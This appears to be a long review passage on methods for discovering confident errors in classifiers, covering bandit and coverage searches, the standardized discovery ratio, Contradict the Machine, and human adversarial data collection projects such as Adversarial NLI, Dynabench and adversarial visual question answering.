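The constant λ controls how much the starting estimate counts. If λ is 2 and the starting estimate is 20%, finding errors in three of four queries from the cluster raises the estimate to 57%.

Coverage has diminishing returns, since a new error adds less when other discovered errors already explain its neighbours. A step-by-step search given the location of every error would therefore come within a constant factor of the best possible result. Bansal and Weld used such a search as their upper bound and tested their method on versions of the same four collections.

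| Collection | Coverage gain over the bandit | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Opinions on films | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The average share of the upper bound is 60.9%. The bandit did worse than querying the least confident predictions, which is unsurprising because it wasn't designed to maximise coverage. The version tested also differed slightly from the original, because Lakkaraju and colleagues hadn't released their code. Bansal and Weld rebuilt the method and grouped the cases with a form of k-means, which the original paper had found to concentrate errors less well.

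For photographs, they compressed the raw pixels and calculated similarity from the result. By this measure, two pictures of the same cat can be far apart if the cat is in different corners of the frame, and pictures of a cat and a dog can be close if both were taken against the same wall. A search that covers the pool well when similarity is measured this way may therefore miss kinds of failure that a person would recognise.

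Crowdworkers only helped prepare the data. On the CrowdFlower platform, they rated how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted animals rated 5 as black. Agreement on a sample of 100 photographs was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### The trouble with rewarding coverage

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison on the same four collections, drawing 1,000 random pools of 1,000 cases from each and allowing 100 queries per search. In all four, querying the cases the classifier was least confident about gave better coverage than the method designed to maximise coverage, the reverse of what Bansal and Weld had reported. The two studies used different pool sizes and, for the photographs, different networks, so the ranking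 may depend on such details.

The formula explains how a search for doubtful cases can do so well. It weights each explained case by the model's confidence in that case, c(x), so the confidence of the error itself hardly matters. Suppose an error is surrounded by ten cases, each with a confidence of 0.95 and a similarity to the error of 0.9. If the model made the error with a confidence of 0.95, finding it adds 9.50 to the coverage. At a confidence of 0.66, it adds 9.21, only 3% less, and such errors are much easier to find. The neighbours count as explained even if the model is right about all of them.

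Maurer and Bennette suggested scoring each error directly by the model's confidence in it. In their utility function, an error made with confidence c adds ln(1/(1 − c)), which is 1.08 at a confidence of 0.66 and 3.00 at 0.95. They then subtract the average distance from the cases in the pool to the nearest error found, to keep favoring a search that spreads out.

### Errors that the confidence scores already predict

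They also raised a more basic objection, which Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) developed further in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. If a model's confidence averages 0.9 over 100 cases and its scores are accurate, about 10 of the predictions are wrong, and a person who labels all 100 will find them. An algorithm that selects 100 such cases and finds 10 errors has therefore done no better than drawing cases with that confidence at random, and has discovered nothing about the model beyond what could be inferred from its scores.

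The measure they use, the standardized discovery ratio, compares the errors found with the number to expect:

SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − c(q))

The sum runs over all the cases q that people labelled. Maurer and Bennette adapted the ratio from a statistic that compares deaths among a group of patients with the number their initial risks would predict. A ratio of 1 means that the search found as many errors as the confidence scores implied. For example, 100 queries with an average confidence of 0.7 should turn up 30 errors, so a search that finds 30 has a ratio of 1. A second search that makes 100 queries with an average confidence of 0.95 should turn up only five. If it finds 15, its ratio is 3, even though it found half as many errors as the first.

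Maurer and Bennette's method, the bandit, the coverage method and the lowest-confidence search had similar ratios on the two collections of film sentences. On the images of cats and dogs, the median ratio for Maurer and Bennette's method was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit and the lowest-confidence search.

The 2020 paper introduced a different search, for images only. It rests on the idea that some confident predictions depend on a fragile clue, such as a light background, and that a small change to the picture will overturn them:

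1. For each image in the pool, a program looks for a slightly altered copy to which the model gives a different label. It starts from a heavily altered copy and moves back towards the original in random steps, keeping the changed label throughout.
2. The program measures the average difference per pixel between the original and the closest copy it finds.
3. It fits a curve showing how large this difference usually is at each level of confidence.
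4. People label the images that needed much less change than others of similar confidence.

The first three steps need no human labels, though the program has to run the model many times on altered copies of every image.

Bennette and colleagues compared this search with random sampling, the lowest-confidence search, the coverage method and the bandit on three collections, using Bansal and Weld's code for the last two methods. They first corrected each model's confidence by temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores with a single constant to match the model's accuracy on held-out cases. Without this step, any search might get a high ratio simply because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Each search ran 1,000 times, with 50 queries per run, on random pools of 2,000 images.

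| Collection | Source of errors | Accuracy on held-out training images | Accuracy on test images | Ratio for the four other searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in training | 81% | 81% | About 1 |
| Celebrity faces, male or female | Trained in colour, tested in grey | 98% | 81% | Nearly 2 |
| Footwear, shoe or not | Far too many rounds of training | 98% | 94% | About 1 |

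On two of the three collections, the earlier methods found about as many errors as the confidence scores predicted. The large fall in accuracy suggests that the exception was the faces, although the paper's discussion names footwear. The coverage method and the lowest-confidence search found the most errors overall because they picked less confident predictions. The new search had the highest ratio of errors found to errors predicted on all three collections. On the cats and dogs, the ratio was about 4 after 20 queries and still above 2 after 50, falling because the most suspicious images come first. The first errors included dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that the model took for cats, which makes sense because it had seen no black cats in training.

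This is a serious problem for the claim that the bandit exploits clusters of errors. If it had found groups with an unusually high error rate and kept querying them, its ratio should have risen well above 1. But 50 queries are few for learning about many groups, and this was again the rebuilt version without the original grouping. There may also have been little to discover, because leaving out the black cats seems to have done the model little harm. Its accuracy was the same on the test images as on images from its own training data.

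A ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that a search is good. On the faces, even random sampling scored nearly 2, because the model was generally overconfident once the colour was gone. A good search should therefore beat random sampling at the same level of confidence. A firm would also run the search only once, so it could get a high ratio by luck. In 20 queries at a confidence of 0.9, a model whose confidence is accurate has a 13% chance of making at least four errors, which gives a ratio of 2 or more. With 100 queries, the chance of a ratio that high is about 0.2%.

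Bennette and colleagues also checked whether the bandit gets stuck in one part of the pool, as Bansal and Weld had feared. All the searches spread over the pool to a similar degree. However, the formula for spread uses the distance from each case in the pool to the nearest labelled case, whether or not the model was wrong about that labelled case. A bandit that samples every group once and then finds all its errors in one group could still score well.

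### What the pool leaves out

No search can find white dogs in a pool that has none. The experiments with planted errors avoided this problem because the researchers removed black cats from the training photographs but left them in the test photographs. A firm that doesn't know what its training data lacks can't make sure that its test photographs include the missing cases.

Rare cases are likely to be missing as well. In the earlier example, the hate-speech filter missed about one hateful page for every 20,000 pages. A random pool of 5,000 pages, the limit that Bansal and Weld set for their test sets, would have only a 22% chance of containing such a page. A larger pool would help, since unlabelled pages are cheap to collect, but it can't include kinds of abuse that appear after the firm collects it.

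The labelling task can also prevent people from reporting an unexpected case in the pool. For example, a person who can only choose "cat" or "dog" cannot report that the picture shows a fox.

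## Contradict the Machine: workers write counterexamples to a model's rules, 2019

A closed-pool search finds only errors that are already in the pool, and the workers in Beat the Machine had little except their own hunches about the classifier to guide them. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined the two approaches. An algorithm picks a text from the pool and a person labels it, much as in Lakkaraju's method. But if the model is right about the text, the person can rewrite it to make the model wrong.

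The worker also gets a short rule that describes the model's behavior, such as "if a review contains 'best' and doesn't contain 'bad', the model will label it positive". The worker then tries to write a negative review that fits the rule. Vandenhof and Law, both at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this on Mechanical Turk and described it in a three-page paper in May 2019. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (Vandenhof, 2019) gave a longer account that October.

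### From a classifier to a few short rules

The rules approximate the classifier using only its labels and confidence scores. The algorithm splits the cases into two sets: those that the model assigns to the critical class with confidence above the threshold, and all the others. It then looks for words that distinguish the two sets. The rules predict how the model will classify a review, which may not match what the review means.

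Each decision rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", each requiring a word to be present or absent. A cap on the number of conditions keeps the rules readable. Each case can fall under at most one rule, so the method can track how productive each rule has been separately.

Vandenhof and Law obtained the rules by adapting CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984. The standard version works like this:

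1. For each word, divide the cases into those that contain it and those that don't.
2. Keep the division that best separates the confident critical predictions from the rest.
3. Repeat this within each part until the parts are pure enough or the rule would get too long.
4. Turn each path that ends in a part made up mostly of confident critical predictions into a rule.

A common measure for step 2 is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of confident critical predictions in a part. It is 0 if all the cases are of one kind and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. In an invented set of 1,000 film reviews, the model confidently calls 300 positive, so the impurity is 0.42. The word "best" occurs in 200 reviews, including 120 of the 300, and dividing the set by this word lowers the average impurity to 0.375. Of those 200 reviews, 40 also contain "bad", and the model confidently calls only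 four of these positive. Of the remaining 160, which contain "best" but not "bad", it confidently calls 116 positive.

The rule "best present, bad absent, therefore positive" thus has a precision of 116/160, or 72.5%, but it covers only 116 of the 300 confident positives. Other rules have to account for the other 184, and the workers never see a confident prediction that no rule covers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had also attached short descriptions to their groups, but they looked for these only among the confident critical predictions. A description such as "contains 'film'" could fit a large group there and still be useless for predicting the model's behaviour, because "film" might be just as common in the reviews that the model classified as negative. The rules in Contradict the Machine have to separate the two sets, so they can at least be used to guess how the model will classify a new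 sentence.

### Identify, modify or reject

The worker sees a text that falls under a rule and that the model has confidently assigned to the critical class. There are three possible actions:

- Identify: if the text doesn't belong to the critical class, the worker says so. The model has made a confident error, and there is no need to write anything.
- Modify: if the model is right, the worker edits the text so that its true label changes but the rule still holds.
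- Reject: if the model is right and the worker can't think of a suitable edit, the worker gives up on the text.

Each action has a fixed cost, and a discovery is worth 1:

utility = 1 − cost of the action if it yields an unknown unknown, and −cost of the action if it doesn't.

A modified text counts as a discovery only if the model still assigns it to the critical class with a confidence above the threshold. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee this. In an invented example, the classifier is a logistic regression, which adds the weights of the words in a review to a constant of −0.2 and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). "Best" has a weight of 2.0, "dull" −1.5, "worst" −2.5 and "awful" −3.0, and every other word has a weight of 0. The threshold is 0.65, and the worker starts with "The best film this year".

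| Review | Does the rule hold? | Model's probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best film this year | Yes | 0.86 | Model is right |
| The worst film this year | No | 0.06 | Model is right |
| The best thing about this film is that it ends | Yes | 0.86 | Unknown unknown |
| The best thing about this dull film is that it ends | Yes | 0.57 | Known unknown |
| The best thing about this awful film is that it ends | Yes | 0.23 | Model is right |

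The easiest way to turn a positive review into a negative one is to swap "best" for "worst", but the model handles that swap correctly. The rule forbids the swap, which pushes the worker towards a sentence in which "best" is misleading. The rule does not exclude "dull" or "awful", though either word would make the attempt fail. If the penalty for an edit is 0.3, the sentence without those words has a utility of 0.7, while the other two attempts that obey the rule each have a utility of −0.3.

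This utility measures how much a worker's answer is worth to whoever runs the search, which may have little to do with what the worker earns. The three-page paper doesn't give the costs of the actions or the workers' pay.

### Choosing a rule by Thompson sampling

Some rules are easier to contradict than others, so the method treats the rules as the arms of a multi-armed bandit. After choosing a rule, it shows the worker a random case from the pool that the rule covers. For each rule it tracks how often workers reject a case, how likely a case is to be an error already, and how likely a modified case is to become one. Call these r (the share rejected among cases the model gets right), a and m. Then the definition of utility implies that the expected utility of a query is

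a × (1 − cost of identifying) + (1 − a) × [(1 − r) × (m − cost of modifying) − r × cost of rejecting].

A query is worth 0.216 on average if a is 0.1, r is 0.2, m is 0.5, and the costs are 0.1 for identifying or rejecting and 0.3 for modifying. But the method has to estimate a and m from past answers, and those estimates are very uncertain for a new rule.

It handles the uncertainty with Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. The method keeps a probability distribution over each rule's possible success rates. To choose a rule, it draws a random value from each distribution and treats those values as the true rates.

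A simple version treats each query as a success or a failure and assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After s successes and f failures, the distribution of the success rate is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with an average of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose rule A has produced three discoveries in 10 queries and rule B one discovery in two.

| Rule | Discoveries | Distribution | Average | Standard deviation |
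|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10 queries | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 in 2 queries | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The draw for B will be higher than the draw for A about 73% of the time, so the method usually picks B but sometimes picks A. If the next three queries for B all fail, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 5), with an average of 0.29, and its chance of being picked drops to 39%. The method may still pick B because seven or eight failures in ten would not be unusual for either rule. Lakkaraju's bandit, by contrast, would always choose the same group given the same record.

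### The experiment on Mechanical Turk

Vandenhof and Law tried the method on three collections of text. Each model was a logistic regression trained on which words occurred in a text, regardless of their order. They compared the full method with Lakkaraju's algorithm.

| Collection | Classes | Gain in utility over Lakkaraju's algorithm | Did showing the rules help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | Positive or negative | 67.5% | No clear benefit |
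| 500,000 food reviews from Amazon | 1–2 stars or 4–5 stars | 32.1% | Yes, greatly |
| 5,000 text messages | Spam or not | 68.5% | Yes, greatly |

Workers found substantial numbers of errors in both ways, by spotting texts that the model had already got wrong and by writing new ones.

Utility subtracts costs from the errors found, so a 67.5% gain in utility does not mean 67.5% more errors. Suppose one text in five is already an error under both methods, and labelling a text costs 0.1. With 100 queries, a search that only labels finds 20 errors at a cost of 10, for a utility of 10. In Contradict the Machine, workers would identify the same 20 errors and modify the other 80 texts. If 30 of these edits worked, the total would be 50 errors. At 0.3 per edit, the utility would be 24, 140% more than for labelling alone. At 0.5 per edit, the same 50 errors would give a utility of 8, 20% less than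 for labelling alone. The case for the method therefore depends largely on how much longer it takes to write a sentence than to label one.

Every error also counts equally toward the gains. An error in the pool is a text that somebody really wrote and that the model might well be given in use. A worker's invented example shows that the model can fail on a certain kind of sentence, but such sentences may be rare. A worker who has thought of "the best thing is that it ends" can then write "the best part is the closing credits" and "the best seat is near the exit". Each would count as a full discovery, which is the sort of repetition Bansal and Weld objected to.

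The short paper compares Contradict the Machine mainly with Lakkaraju's algorithm and doesn't report a comparison with Beat the Machine. The results therefore don't show whether giving workers a rule is better than letting them try out sentences and see the model's output. Rules give workers some direction before their first attempt, but live feedback is more accurate because it comes from the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

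The method also assumes that workers know the true label, which is riskier when they write the text themselves. If a worker labels an edited review negative when it is still clearly positive, the model will probably be confident and right, but the system will record an error. Careless edits therefore score well. The short paper mentions no separate judges like those in Beat the Machine.

### When the rules and the bandit made a difference

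To see which parts of the method mattered, Vandenhof and Law ran it once without showing workers any rules and once with rules chosen at random instead of by the bandit.

Choosing rules at random instead of with the bandit made no large difference to the utility. One possible reason is that the bandit had too little information to learn from. If two rules have true success rates of 30% and 50%, the observed difference after ten queries each has a standard error of 21 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. Another possible reason is that workers can write counterexamples to almost any rule. A bandit helps most when errors are concentrated in a few places, as in a pool where the model gets only the chihuahuas wrong, and much less when workers can produce errors wherever it sends them. Random choice is also simpler, which is convenient for a firm.

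Hiding the rules did much more harm on the food reviews and the text messages, but not on the film reviews. Vandenhof and Law attribute the exception to the low precision of the film rules (60.7%). The model did not confidently predict "positive" for about four in ten of the film reviews that fitted a rule.

The precision may even overstate how useful such a rule is to a worker. It is an average over all the reviews that fit the rule, most of which are presumably positive, but the worker has to write a negative one. Suppose a rule covers 100 reviews, 85 positive and 15 negative, and the model confidently calls 58 of the positive ones and three of the negative ones positive. The precision is 61%, but the model is confidently wrong about only three of the 15 negative reviews, or 20%. If the precision were 95%, the model would confidently call all but five of the 100 reviews positive, so it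 would be confidently wrong about at least ten of the 15 negative ones. The negative reviews that workers write may differ from those in the pool, but the comparison suggests why imprecise rules don't help much.

On the film reviews, the method did 67.5% better than Lakkaraju's algorithm even though the rules brought no clear benefit, so most of the improvement probably came from letting people rewrite the texts. A firm can measure the precision of its rules on unlabelled texts before it hires anyone. If the precision is low, it could reasonably skip the rules and ask people to edit the texts without them.

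### Did the planted bias flatter the method?

Vandenhof and Law biased the training data so that there would be enough errors to find. They sorted the training texts into clusters and threw one away. They also balanced the classes, presumably by training on equal numbers from each, even where one class was much rarer than the other.

This can produce many confident errors by itself. Suppose 10% of messages are spam, but a model trains on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages. The ratio of spam to ordinary messages in training is then nine times the real ratio, so the model's odds of spam will be about nine times too high. A type of message that is spam 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3) gets a score of 75% (odds of 3 to 1). If spam is the critical class and the threshold is 65%, the model confidently flags every message of this type, and about three-quarters of those flags are wrong.

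Biases of this kind are realistic. According to Popordanoska et al. (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, unknown unknowns often occur when classes are unbalanced, when the training sample is skewed or when the world changes after training. But the researchers had added a bias to each of the three models in the experiment. Lakkaraju's experiments had included one case that was more natural, the move from electronics reviews to book reviews.

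The planted bias almost certainly raised the number of errors, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many a firm would find in an ordinary classifier. It is less clear whether the bias also exaggerated the workers' advantage over Lakkaraju's algorithm. An algorithm that only selects cases from a pool needs errors in the pool, and the bias put them there. People who write new texts don't need the bias, because a model that ignores word order has weaknesses unrelated to missing data. "It is good, not bad" and "It is bad, not good" contain exactly the same words, so such a model must give them the same score and get at least one of them wrong. On a less biased model, the algorithm might therefore find very few errors while the workers still found plenty. But the bias could also have increased the workers' advantage, for instance by making the model rely more heavily on a few words and so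 making the rules more precise. Running the same experiment with and without the bias would show how it affected the comparison.

### Beyond word counts

Vandenhof and Law treat the model as a black box, so their method doesn't require one that works with separate words. One could fit the same kind of rules to a neural network that reads whole sentences, but they might be less precise. A network that handles context well will classify "the best thing about this film is that it ends" as negative, and the rule about "best" will be wrong. The better a model handles context, the less of its behaviour a short list of words can capture, and the more workers have to rely on their own ideas.

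With photographs, the difficulty is mainly for the workers. Lakkaraju and colleagues described each photograph by a list of 1s and 0s that recorded whether certain small patches, called super-pixels, were present. A decision-tree algorithm would run on these lists just as well as on words. But a worker can hardly act on a rule like "patch 17 present, patch 40 absent", and even with a clear rule the worker would still have to find or make a suitable picture, the obstacle that Han and colleagues pointed to in 2021. Image generators have since made pictures much easier to produce, though an error on a generated picture may be due to an oddity that real photographs don't have.

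*What Should You Know?* uses concepts instead of patches. People specify which concepts a scene-recognition model should use. Then, with software that shows what the model responds to, they describe which concepts it does use. A rule about concepts might read "bathtub present, therefore bathroom", and almost anyone could think of a counterexample, such as a bathtub in a showroom.

Rewriting doesn't work for some kinds of data. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) presents rules that a program extracted from records of hepatitis patients, where the classes are "live" and "die". A worker can turn a good review into a bad one by changing its words, but nobody can edit a patient's record and know whether the resulting patient would have lived. The doctor in this paper therefore has the smaller task of reading the rule and judging whether it makes sense, for example by pointing out that the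 model relies on an irrelevant feature.

Such a judgement is quick and can cover a whole group of predictions. It may also draw attention to regions that would be missed by looking only where the model is uncertain. In an artificial example in the same paper, 140 rounds of labelling a learner's most uncertain points still missed entire clusters of confident errors. But a doctor's objection to a rule is weaker evidence than a counterexample. The rule may misrepresent the model, or the model may be right for a reason the doctor hasn't considered, whereas a negative review that the model confidently classifies as positive is an error even if the rule is inaccurate.

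## Writing questions and sentences that language models get wrong, 2017 to 2022

Vandenhof and Law's workers rewrote short texts to fool models based only on which words occurred. Language researchers were doing the same with more capable models, and some knew of the earlier work. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), for example, cites the 2015 article on Beat the Machine as a search for "unknown unknowns". But the language projects generally dropped the confidence threshold and counted any wrong answer, so their collections mix unknown unknowns with known unknowns.

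### Builders and breakers

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest called Build It Break It. "Builders" supplied programs that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and "breakers" tried to find where those programs failed. The breakers were three university teams and a company, not crowdworkers.

A breaker took a sentence from a supplied set and changed it slightly to make a pair, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!". The pair broke a program if it got one sentence right and the other wrong. If the sentences differ in only one way, that difference probably explains the failure. One team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turned a complaint into mild praise, and all six programs missed the change.

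Each program broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. These rates understate the programs' errors, because a program that got both sentences in a pair wrong didn't count as broken. That probably happened often, since the programs' average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were only 0.46 to 0.53.

Each breaker team's score was the share of its pairs that broke a program, weighted by the program's ordinary accuracy and averaged over the programs. The two teams that wrote their changes by hand scored 31 and 29, while the two that mainly generated them with software scored 19 and 7. But the breakers supplied the correct labels for their own sentences, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of these labels questionable and recommended an outside check.

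### Quiz writers who could see the evidence

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited people who already wrote difficult Quizbowl questions for fun. In Quizbowl, an American school and university competition, someone reads out a paragraph of clues that go from hard to easy, and the first player to recognise the answer interrupts. The writers tried to make a program answer wrongly, or at least late, while keeping the question fair for people.

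As the writers typed, an interface displayed the program's top five guesses and highlighted the words that contributed most to its answer. For the neural network, a word's importance was roughly how much the probability of the answer would fall if the word were removed. In one example, a writer began a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the program got the answer immediately. The writer then described Pohl's job instead of naming him, and the program wrongly guessed Chopin.

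Unlike the rules in Contradict the Machine, the highlights related to the model's answer to the text on the screen, and writers could see at once whether an edit had worked. In interviews, writers said the interface was most useful for exposing clues they hadn't realised were stock. But edit logs and interviews can't show how much the highlights helped beyond the live guesses. That would require comparing these writers with others who saw only the guesses.

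The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search engine that matched clues to stored text and 406 against a neural network. Wallace and colleagues then checked that the questions weren't just badly written. Experienced players answered 60 of them and 60 ordinary championship questions. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and they interrupted the new ones earlier.

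Programs did much worse on questions written to fool the search engine. A state-of-the-art system had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on these.

In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased a familiar clue and 25% needed several steps of reasoning. One of these asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae, and a program answered "Battle of Thermopylae" instead of 450. Another 26% used clues that were new to the programs. These reveal gaps in what a program has stored more than weaknesses in how it handles language.

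### Adversarial NLI

The largest of the early projects, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), used crowdworkers to study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Models were already right about 90% of the time on the standard test sets. Nie and colleagues suspected that the models did this partly by relying on accidental patterns in how people had phrased the statements.

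Workers on Mechanical Turk went through the following loop:

1. The worker gets a short text and one of the three labels, and writes a statement for which that label is correct.
2. The model immediately answers, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have been fooled.
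5. Two other people label the statement without relying on the writer's word. If they disagree, a third decides.

In one case the text was a news report about a motorcyclist who had hit a lamppost, and the worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." The model answered that this was neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. The worker explained that lampposts don't typically move.

As in Beat the Machine, workers earned a bonus only if other people confirmed the error. But the bonus didn't depend on the model's confidence, and workers couldn't choose which kind of mistake to look for, because the task assigned the label.

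The workers' explanations are guesses. For a text about a murdered journalist, a worker wrote that someone else had "laid waste to" him, and suggested that the model didn't recognise the phrase. Replacing the phrase with "killed" would be a simple test. If the model still got the answer wrong, the explanation would be mistaken or incomplete.

### Three rounds against stronger models

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and asked workers to write sentences it would get wrong. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018. Later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models, a more powerful successor. A random member of the group answered each time so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round also added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia texts.

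| Round | Texts | Attempts where model and writer disagreed | Attempts that became verified errors | Mean time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3 min 19 s |
| 2 | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5 min 55 s |
| 3 | All sources | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4 min 44 s |
| 3 | Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 5 min 37 s |

The share of verified errors more than halved between the first two rounds, but part of the fall may come from raising the limit on tries per text from five to ten. If half the texts yielded an error at the first attempt and the other half never did, workers limited to five tries would find one error in every six attempts (17%). With a limit of ten, they would find one in every eleven (9%) against the same model. The fairest comparison is between the Wikipedia texts in rounds two and three, when the limit stayed at ten. The rate for those texts fell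 much less, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

The table also shows why apparent errors need checking, since verifiers confirmed 62% of them in the first round and only 49% in the second and third. Unconfirmed errors stayed at 9% to 11% of all attempts, while confirmed errors became rarer. So the better the model, the larger the share of apparent errors that are the writer's mistakes or matters of opinion.

Nie and colleagues report a respectable Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the round, for agreement between the writers and the first two verifiers. They calculated it on the development and test sets, which contain only errors that the verifiers had confirmed, so agreement must have been lower across everything that workers claimed as an error.

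### What the models got wrong

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist categorize all 3,200 errors in the development sets by what a reader has to do to reach the right label. An error could fall into several categories. A second linguist labelled 200 of the errors, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main categories.

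| What the reader needs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or plausibility judgements from outside the text | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Basic steps such as negation, comparison and synonyms | 31% | 41% | 50% |
| Wordplay, implied meaning or unusual syntax | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 25% | 29% | 28% |

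The linguist disputed the label of only 2% to 3% of the pairs, which suggests that the verification worked.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the share of errors involving numbers may have dropped slightly in round two because the models had learned to handle numbers. The large drop came in round three, when the texts changed. Numbers played a part in 40% of all errors on Wikipedia texts, compared with 17% for news and 4% for fiction. These figures imply that the share among round three's Wikipedia errors was also about 40%, the same as in round one. Errors with numbers may have become rarer, but apparently no faster than other errors.

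Training on the collected examples made the models better at this kind of test. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on the second round's test set and from 22% to 44% on the third round's. Guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy on the older test sets hardly changed. Ipeirotis's group had made their classifier worse by adding the errors people found, but Nie and colleagues mixed their collected examples with a large amount of ordinary data and included attempts the model had got right.

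It is less clear what the models had learned. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on the workers' statements alone, without the texts they referred to. It scored 46% and 43% on the same two test sets, almost as well as the model trained with the texts. To score above chance without them, the model must have relied on how workers phrased true and false statements, which is the kind of shortcut the project was meant to remove. The gap between the two models may be small because the questions were too hard for the texts to help much.

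### Dynabench

Adversarial NLI became the starting point for Dynabench, a website on which people tried to fool current models in several tasks. Its builders wanted tests that would change as models improved instead of becoming too easy. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that ran submitted models on the site's own computers, so developers no longer reported their own scores. *Dynatask* (2022) gave other researchers software for setting up new tasks.

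Kiela and colleagues report validated error rates of 33% for inference, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. They calculate each rate by dividing human-validated errors by all examples. The inference rate can't cover all 170,294 examples listed beside it, because about 169,000 of those come from Adversarial NLI, where the overall rate was 9.5%. It may cover only the newest round. Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing the tasks, which used different models and interfaces.

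An experiment in the sentiment task compared two ways of asking for errors. Some workers wrote a sentence from scratch, while others edited a real review. The edited sentences were more varied, and workers usually changed the original text substantially. This supports letting people modify an existing text, as in Contradict the Machine. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts because they considered the subject too complex for crowdworkers.

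Each example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier collections of inference questions. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models improve, because workers will need more attempts to find each error. They argue that the examples may still be worth the money if the tests stay difficult for longer.

### Questions about pictures

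The difficulty of getting new pictures had held back open search for images. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by having workers write new questions about existing pictures. The workers tried to write questions that would fool the program that had won the 2020 contest on a standard set of questions about pictures. In a typical success, a worker asked how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. The correct answer was four, but three other models later answered one, one and two.

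Workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed the program had got 43.7% of them wrong. Two other people judged each claim, and a third broke ties. They also had to agree that the question was valid, meaning the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. This left 28,522 verified errors, or 37.7% of all the questions. Workers needed about five tries and four minutes on average to produce a verified error.

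The checkers accepted 86% of the claims, far more than in Adversarial NLI, but the two figures measure different things. In the picture task, a worker looked at the program's answer and decided whether to call it wrong. In Adversarial NLI, the system recorded an apparent error whenever the model's label differed from the one assigned to the worker, even if the worker had written a poor statement.

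### Do the errors carry over to other models?

People who write examples to fool one model may learn its peculiarities, so their examples may be of little use for understanding other models. Sheng and colleagues could measure this directly because they also tested a second model with the same design as the original but a different random starting point in training.

| Program | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on the workers' questions |
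|---|---|---|
| The one workers tried to fool | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| Its twin | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| VisualBERT, a different design | 70.4% | 28.7% |
| Always giving the commonest answer for the type of question | not reported | 27.4% |

The original program's accuracy fell by 63 percentage points and its twin's by 45. So about 70% of the fall also occurred in a program that no worker had tried to fool, and the rest seems to reflect peculiarities of the original. Sheng and colleagues note that the gap may also arise because they used some of the workers' questions to choose the best version of every program except the original. Most of the other programs did no better than always giving the most common answer, while people reached 91% accuracy.

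Workers kept only the questions that the target model got wrong, so that model is bound to score low on a collection of this kind. The collection therefore can't be used to compare it fairly with other models. In Adversarial NLI, BERT did better than RoBERTa on the rounds that had targeted RoBERTa, although BERT was weaker on ordinary tests.

How well errors carry over from one model to another also depends on which model people attack. The quiz questions written against the search engine also fooled neural networks. The accuracy of one network that nobody had targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. But questions written against a neural network hardly affected the search engine. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the search engine depends on particular words, such as names, and that the network is more sensitive to phrasing. This would explain the difference, because removing a name deprives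 every system of a clue, while odd phrasing confuses only some of them.

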